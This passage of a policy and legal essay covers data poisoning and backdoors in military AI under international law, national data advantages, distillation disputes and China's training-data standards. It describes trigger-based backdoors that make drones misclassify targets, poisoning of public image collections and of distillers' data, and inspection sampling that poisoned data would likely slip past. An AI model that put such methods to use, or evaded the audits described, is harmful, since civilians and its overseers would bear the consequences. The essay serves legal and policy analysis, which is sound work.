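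Corn and Jensen compare sabotage to espionage, which no rule of international law forbids as such. White, also writing in Articles of War, regards this lack of a rule as a defect. The law of war starts to apply when an armed conflict begins, and it does not cover earlier preparations even if the harm they cause appears during the conflict. Human rights law might restrict some operations that foreseeably affect civilian systems, but it applies only to a limited extent outside a state's own territory.

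White therefore looks to the Martens Clause, which preserves basic humanitarian principles in cases that treaties do not cover. The orthodox view is that the clause is part of the law of war and does not apply in peacetime. White suggests that it could apply more widely, but concedes that this would not produce precise rules or solve the problem of proving who was responsible.

International law may be of little help to victims. *Zero Day Delivery* (2024), a law-review note about hacks of the machine-learning software that US forces use for logistics, predicts that American lawyers will rely mainly on domestic law.

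### Ruses, attacks and perfidy in war

Once a war has begun, deceiving an enemy's machines is usually lawful. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, 2024), Kwik says that countermeasures against AI, like smokescreens and jamming, are generally lawful ruses. A backdoor that made drones overlook tanks marked with a white stripe would be much like camouflage.

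The rules are stricter for an "attack", which Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines as an act of violence against the adversary. An attacker must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. White says that poisoning during a war may count as an attack if the saboteur can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage, even after a delay. But Articles of War's *CyCon 2026 Series* notes that lawyers have long disagreed about how much harm makes a cyber operation an attack.

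*The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law*, published by Articles of War, describes a dispute over whether data is an "object" under the law of war. If it is, the rules that protect civilian objects could cover a hospital's training data. If it isn't, a lawyer might argue that corrupting the data matters only when it causes harm outside the computer.

A backdoor can be planted before a war and triggered during it, which makes the legal question harder. The law of war can apply to presenting the trigger even if it doesn't cover the earlier corruption of the data. Poisoning that needs no trigger involves no such wartime act, so it leaves a larger gap in the law.

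In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Kwik imagines an army that gives villagers toy turtles patterned so that the enemy's autonomous guns mistake them for rifles. The guns kill dozens of people. Kwik argues that handing out the turtles was itself an attack, because the army meant to harm civilians. The same reasoning would apply to a backdoor that made drones fire on anyone carrying a certain bag.

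William Boothby, a former legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, focuses on who controls the weapon. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes over an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm. A state that merely deflects the missile probably does not become the attacker. A backdoor falls between these cases, because the saboteur chooses how the weapon will misbehave but not when the enemy will launch it.

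Perfidy, unlike an ordinary ruse, is unlawful. It means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy after falsely leading them to believe that the law protects someone or something, such as a medical convoy. This could happen if a backdoor made drones classify marked armoured vehicles as ambulances, and the vehicles' crews used this protection to get close to enemy soldiers and kill them.

Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei, considers whether an army can commit perfidy by fooling a machine. On one reading, which is closer to the treaty's wording, it cannot, because a machine has no beliefs to betray. White, Kwik and Velenczei prefer a test based on whether the machine held its fire because it classified the target as protected. Under the first reading, an army would make itself more vulnerable by building weapons that reliably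 spare ambulances, and might stop building them.

Intent may be easier to establish for a backdoor than for a pattern worn on clothing. Kwik points out that soldiers might discover that certain sunglasses stop a tank from firing at them, but not know that its software classifies the wearer as Red Cross staff. Someone who labels training pictures of armoured vehicles "ambulance", however, has chosen a protected status. An investigator would still need the training data to prove that choice.

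### Responsibility for civilian deaths

Suppose a saboteur corrupts a model so that it misses tanks, but the model also begins to mistake tractors for tanks, and an army using it kills farmers. Kwik would make responsibility depend on how far the saboteur could foresee the harm. If the harm was foreseeable enough, the main duty to take precautions would pass from the army to the saboteur. The case is harder when neither side could have predicted what the system would do.

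Responsibility is even harder to assign when a person makes the final decision. If a poisoned decision-support system recommends a strike and an officer approves it, Kwik asks whether it was reasonable to follow the advice and whether the saboteur could have expected the officer to do so. Boothby leaves open who would be criminally responsible when one person fires a weapon and another interferes with its AI. Each side would have an incentive to blame the other, and a careless army could falsely claim sabotage to excuse its own mistake.

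Homeland Security Newswire warns that a state poisoning training data only to fool a targeting system could also cause economic losses and civilian harm. For instance, an intelligence agency might corrupt a public collection of satellite pictures to hide missile launchers, and a relief organisation might then use the same pictures to train a model that finds damaged roads.

Conti proposes applying the wartime principles voluntarily, by targeting only military systems and using triggers that appear only in clearly defined military situations. A rare trigger would probably spare the relief organisation. It would offer less protection if the agency had lowered the quality of the whole collection, or if the backdoor also responded to similar signals. White thinks planners should consider how essential the affected civilian systems are and whether anyone could undo the damage. An agency could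 withdraw its false pictures after a peace agreement, but it could not withdraw the copies or retrain the models that other people had already built from them.

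## Whether control over data gives a state a lasting advantage

A state may hope to stay ahead of its rivals by keeping data to itself. How long that lead lasts depends on how quickly the data becomes outdated and whether rivals can copy it or find a substitute.

### Possession, denial and soundness

Control over data can mean possession (having data that others lack), denial (keeping data away from rivals) or soundness (keeping one's own data free of corruption). A policy that helps with one can hurt another. For example, a state that shares its combat footage strengthens its allies but also creates more copies for an enemy to steal.

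A closed collection is easier to guard but usually narrower. Suppose an air force wants a model to recognise 100 types of vehicle. Its own guarded pictures cover 60 of them. A public collection covers 95, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a saboteur has made it useless for 20 of those. A model trained on the guarded pictures would miss 40 types, while one trained on the public collection would miss an average of 7. That average understates the danger of sabotage, because the enemy would have picked the 20 types it planned to attack with.

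The air force could train on both and hold back some of the guarded pictures for testing. The tests would expose a crude fault in any of the 60 types those pictures cover, but would miss a backdoor if its trigger appeared in none of them.

Staheli thinks China's leading laboratories have sounder data because they control more of its collection, whereas American developers share the same few web collections. But a closed national system also has fewer outside sources for correcting its mistakes or filling the gaps its censors leave.

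### Combat footage from Ukraine

Good military data is scarce. Goldman and Grossman call the lack of plentiful, high-quality data a "fundamental limitation" in specialised fields such as warfare. They explain that models, by contrast, became good at writing code partly because the web is full of it and software can easily check whether an answer works.

Ukraine has an unusually large supply of combat drone footage. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022. Such footage can show whether a drone hit the tank it was chasing, so a model can learn from the results of attacks as well as from what targets look like. A training range offers far fewer examples, and people there don't act as they would if their lives were at risk.

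In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's newly appointed defence minister, said the country would set up a system for allies to train AI models on its combat data. How long Ukraine's advantage lasts would depend partly on the terms. If an ally trains its model on Ukrainian computers and leaves with only the finished model, Ukraine can bargain with the same data again when the model goes out of date, which it couldn't do if the ally took a copy. Keeping the data in one place would also limit how many people could tamper with it, but a single corrupt labeller there could affect every army that used the system.

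Ukraine's data advantage is mainly over countries that have not fought a drone war. Russia films the same battlefield from the other side and can share its footage with its own partners. The data is also specific to a particular place and enemy. A model trained to find Russian armour in Ukrainian fields may be of little use for finding ships in the Pacific.

Some military AI needs little of this data. In the drones that Goldman and Grossman describe, a human operator marks a target and the software looks for the same patch of pixels in later frames, so it does not have to recognise what the target is. More expensive weapons have used this technique since the 1970s.

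### Factory records and scarce text

China's claim to a data advantage rests on data from its factories, warehouses and shops rather than from combat. When a model controls a robot, each success or failure can become a labelled training example. Staheli argues that rivals would struggle to collect such data without using AI on a similar scale. China's weaker privacy rules also let companies collect more facial images, location data and video, which helps with recognising people and tracking vehicles.

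Staheli adds that the Chinese government can compel companies and research institutes to pool their data. American organisations may hold more or better data, but have commercial and legal reasons not to combine it. However, the New York Times reported that Chinese laboratories also struggle to combine data. The power to compel sharing gives China little advantage if officials seldom use it or if the records are too different to merge.

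China is weakest in text data. According to Zou, Zhang Xi of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications says Chinese data makes up 1.3% of the datasets used for large models worldwide. This is compatible with Miao Wei's figure that China produces more than a quarter of the world's data, because his figure covers every kind of recording, not just the data developers train on. Zhang says the shortage, together with copyright restrictions, pushes Chinese developers towards machine-translated and synthetic text, which makes data corruption worse.

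### Rules that keep data from rivals

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It covers datasets above a set size, such as the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. Removing names or encrypting the records doesn't exempt them. The rule bans data brokers from selling such data to those countries but permits some employment, investment and supply contracts if the American company meets security requirements.

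One of the rule's examples involves a chatbot that can reveal the health records it was trained on. A company that knowingly licensed the chatbot to its Chinese parent company would break the rule, even though the licence did not mention the records. The department therefore recognises that sending a model abroad can also send its training data abroad.

The rule protects secrets better than it protects a technological lead. A Chinese intelligence service can't easily replace the location records of American soldiers, but a Chinese hospital that wants a model to detect tumours can train it on data from Chinese patients. The rule also does nothing about data that a rival has already bought or stolen.

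China also restricts data exports. Its Data Security Law of 2021 allows export controls on data related to national security, and companies must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. In March 2024 regulators dropped the assessment requirement for data that the authorities have not identified as important. Strict controls have a drawback for China as well, since a Chinese company with factories in several countries may want to train one model on records from all of them.

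### The dispute over distillation

A rival that can't get the data may still get much of what a model learned from it. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company that sells access to a chatbot therefore gives rivals a way to gain some of the benefit of its training data.

The US government promised this spring to fight Chinese distillation of American models. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would worry China's laboratories. In September, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported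 in November that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

People who accept that distillation happens disagree about how much it explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Staheli also credits Chinese engineers with making better use of limited hardware. Goldman and Grossman presume that DeepSeek relied on American models but point out that it also developed new algorithms. American companies want protection and Chinese companies want credit for their own work, so all sides have an interest in the answer.

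Distilled answers could matter a great deal in the later stages of training even if they make up a tiny share of all the training data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. That would be about 0.05% of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports for its larger V4 model, but nearly 5% of the 330 billion tokens of demonstrations that the K2 Team used for fine-tuning.

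Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. The copier depends on the stronger model remaining available and may inherit its faults, including hidden traits like those seen in subliminal learning. A company that spotted the copying could poison the copier's data by returning subtly wrong answers. Distillation also doesn't work on a targeting model that no outsider can query, so closed military data may keep its value longer than the data behind a public chatbot.

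### A standard that joins security with censorship

China's rules on training data security took effect in November 2025. The main document is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). It covers services offered to the public and treats forbidden content much more strictly than poisoning.

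| | "Illegal and unhealthy" content | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers look for it? | Yes, by filtering all training data | No, but the standard recommends it |
| Limit for each source | 5%, above which developers may not use the source | None |
| Part of the assessment? | Required | Optional |

A companion standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists the risks that count as illegal and unhealthy. They include inciting subversion of state power, "harming the national image" and promoting terrorism, along with discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. The standard suggests using a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to find such material. It also calls for test questions about China's political system and image that a chatbot should not refuse to answer, so a developer can't satisfy the censors by making the chatbot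 avoid politics.

An earlier draft of the data standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), named data poisoning as a main risk but did not specifically tell developers to search for it. The final version tells them what to look for, which is either many mislabelled or irrelevant examples meant to make a model worse overall, or examples with a particular feature meant to cause particular errors.

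Several requirements would help against sabotage, whatever the censors' motives. Developers must record the web address or supplier of each piece of data and mark each training batch so that they can trace its contents. They must use several sources for each language and type of data, with no source below 1%. The companion standard requires someone other than the labeller to review the labels, which makes sabotage by a single labeller harder.

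The inspections are designed to find common problems. Inspectors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, the sample would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. Software must also check at least a tenth of the data, which would include about 25 of the poisoned documents. But a search for subversive keywords would probably miss a backdoor written as a technical note.

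The companion standard requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, but the TrojAI programme found no way to be certain that a backdoor is gone. CSET also questions how far China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

The censorship may even weaken the data. A developer that uses foreign data must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion from mainland China in the same training batch, though the standard gives no number. Because Chinese text is scarce, this requirement increases demand for plentiful, politically safe sources, including state media. The resulting dataset might cover any subject that censors control poorly, even if it is well documented and free of backdoors.

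### The security ministry's warnings and the 11.2% figure

China's Ministry of State Security, which also warns about "value infiltration", warned on 5 August 2025 that polluted training data could raise a model's harmful output by 11.2% even if only 0.01% of the data were false text. According to Zou, the ministry also described "recursive pollution", in which false text written by one model enters the training data of the next, and proposed supervising data sources more strictly and cleaning data regularly.

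The ministry attributed the 11.2% figure only to "research". Three days later, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2025) repeated the figure and added that 0.001% of false text raises harmful output by 7.2%, again without naming a study. The second figure closely matches the medical-misinformation study by Alber and colleagues, in which more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at 0.001%, according to TechSpot. The ministry's figure therefore very probably comes from the same study, at ten times that share of false text.

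If so, the warning turned a narrow result into a general rule. The study covered only deliberate medical falsehoods, while the ministry's idea of pollution also includes carelessly written web pages and political opinions. The wording also leaves it unclear whether the 11.2% rise is a relative increase or a number of percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 20% of questions, a relative increase would take it to about 22%, and a rise in percentage points would take it to about 31%.

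The same share of poison doesn't always have the same effect. *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, by Tangermann, quotes the study as reporting a 4.8% rise in harmful content when vaccine misinformation replaced 0.001% of 100 billion training tokens. The attack used 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. In the Chinese newspaper's two figures, ten times as much false text increased the harm by only about half. Multiplying the ministry's figure up or down to suit another dataset would therefore give the wrong answer, though neither point makes the danger trivial.

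On 21 April 2026 the ministry issued another warning, this one specifically about data poisoning, according to Trivium China (2026). OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, describes a covert trade in false data and backdoors. It mentions foreign interference but names no foreign government. By early May, China's internet regulator had added data poisoning to a four-month campaign against AI abuses, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026).

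The warnings show that Chinese officials take the subject seriously. They may also find it useful, because a government that calls both sabotage and unwelcome opinion "pollution" can use the same campaign against both.

### Why a lead in data may not last

*Messier than Oil* (2020), a CSET paper by Chahal, Fedasiuk and Flynn, disputes the popular idea that data is a general resource like oil, and that China must therefore lead in military AI because it has more of it. Unlike oil, which can power both tanks and tractors, data is useful only for certain tasks, so even a billion shopping records won't train a missile to recognise a ship.

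Military data also goes out of date. Suppose one army starts a war with a million labelled pictures of enemy vehicles and its rival has none, and each then collects 50,000 a month. If the pictures stay useful indefinitely, the first army will still have twice as many after 20 months. But if new camouflage and equipment make each picture useless after six months, the original million will be worthless by then and each army will have 300,000 useful pictures. An army that collected 150,000 a month would keep a threefold lead for as long as both armies kept up their rates. A lasting advantage would then come from the means to collect and label new pictures, such as drones, sensors and people, rather than from the archive.

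Google, for example, stayed ahead through a series of temporary advantages, replacing each one before competitors caught up. Goldman and Grossman recount that in the 2000s the company built new systems for storing and processing enormous amounts of data. Competitors had nothing similar until an open-source version, Hadoop, appeared, and by then Google had moved on to the next generation.

Extra data also brings diminishing returns. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that when data is the main constraint, a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to D^(−0.095), where D is the amount of training data. If a state had three times as much data as its rival, its model's error would be only about 10% lower (3^(−0.095) ≈ 0.90). The formula describes general text, so it is little help in judging the advantage of a state that has the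 only pictures of a new weapon. Goldman and Grossman add that better data can make up for having less, and that small specialised models often match the largest ones at particular tasks.

Synthetic data can fill some gaps. An army with ten photographs of a tank can use software to generate thousands more from other angles and in different weather. But the software can't reveal what a secret vehicle looks like or how enemy crews will behave under fire. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, has a similar limit because those outputs reflect only what the first model has learned. Rivals will therefore find it hardest to replace data about things they have never been able to observe.

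The argument for a lasting advantage is therefore strongest where using a model produces the data to train the next one, as in Staheli's account of Chinese factories. But Staheli also credits American export controls on advanced chips with keeping Chinese models behind so far, which suggests that a shortage of computing power can still hold back a country rich in data.

### What would settle the matter

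Ukraine could measure how quickly combat data loses its value. Its developers could train a model on footage collected up to a certain month and test it, without retraining, on footage from each of the following 12 months. They could then repeat the test with two other versions of the model, one trained on ten times as much old footage and one with a small amount of new footage added. If the new footage restored more accuracy than the extra old footage, continuing to collect footage would matter more than having a large archive.

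An allied government could test whether rivals could manage without the Ukrainian footage by giving it to one team and giving another the same budget to spend on public pictures, simulation and its own exercises. Both teams would build models to find the same vehicles in places neither had seen. If the second team caught up within a few months, having the footage would give only a short lead. If it never caught up on the tasks that mattered most in battle, the footage would be worth guarding closely. The same comparison using factory records could test Staheli's argument about China.

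Chinese companies may already have records that could settle the distillation dispute. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires developers who fine-tune on AI-generated text to record which service produced it, which version, and when. A company that followed the standard would know how much text it had taken from American models, and could train a copy of its model without that text to compare the two. If the copy lost most of the original's gains over earlier Chinese models, the American official would be right that distillation is the main cause of the narrowing gap. If it lost only a little, limiting access to American models would do much less to preserve their lead.
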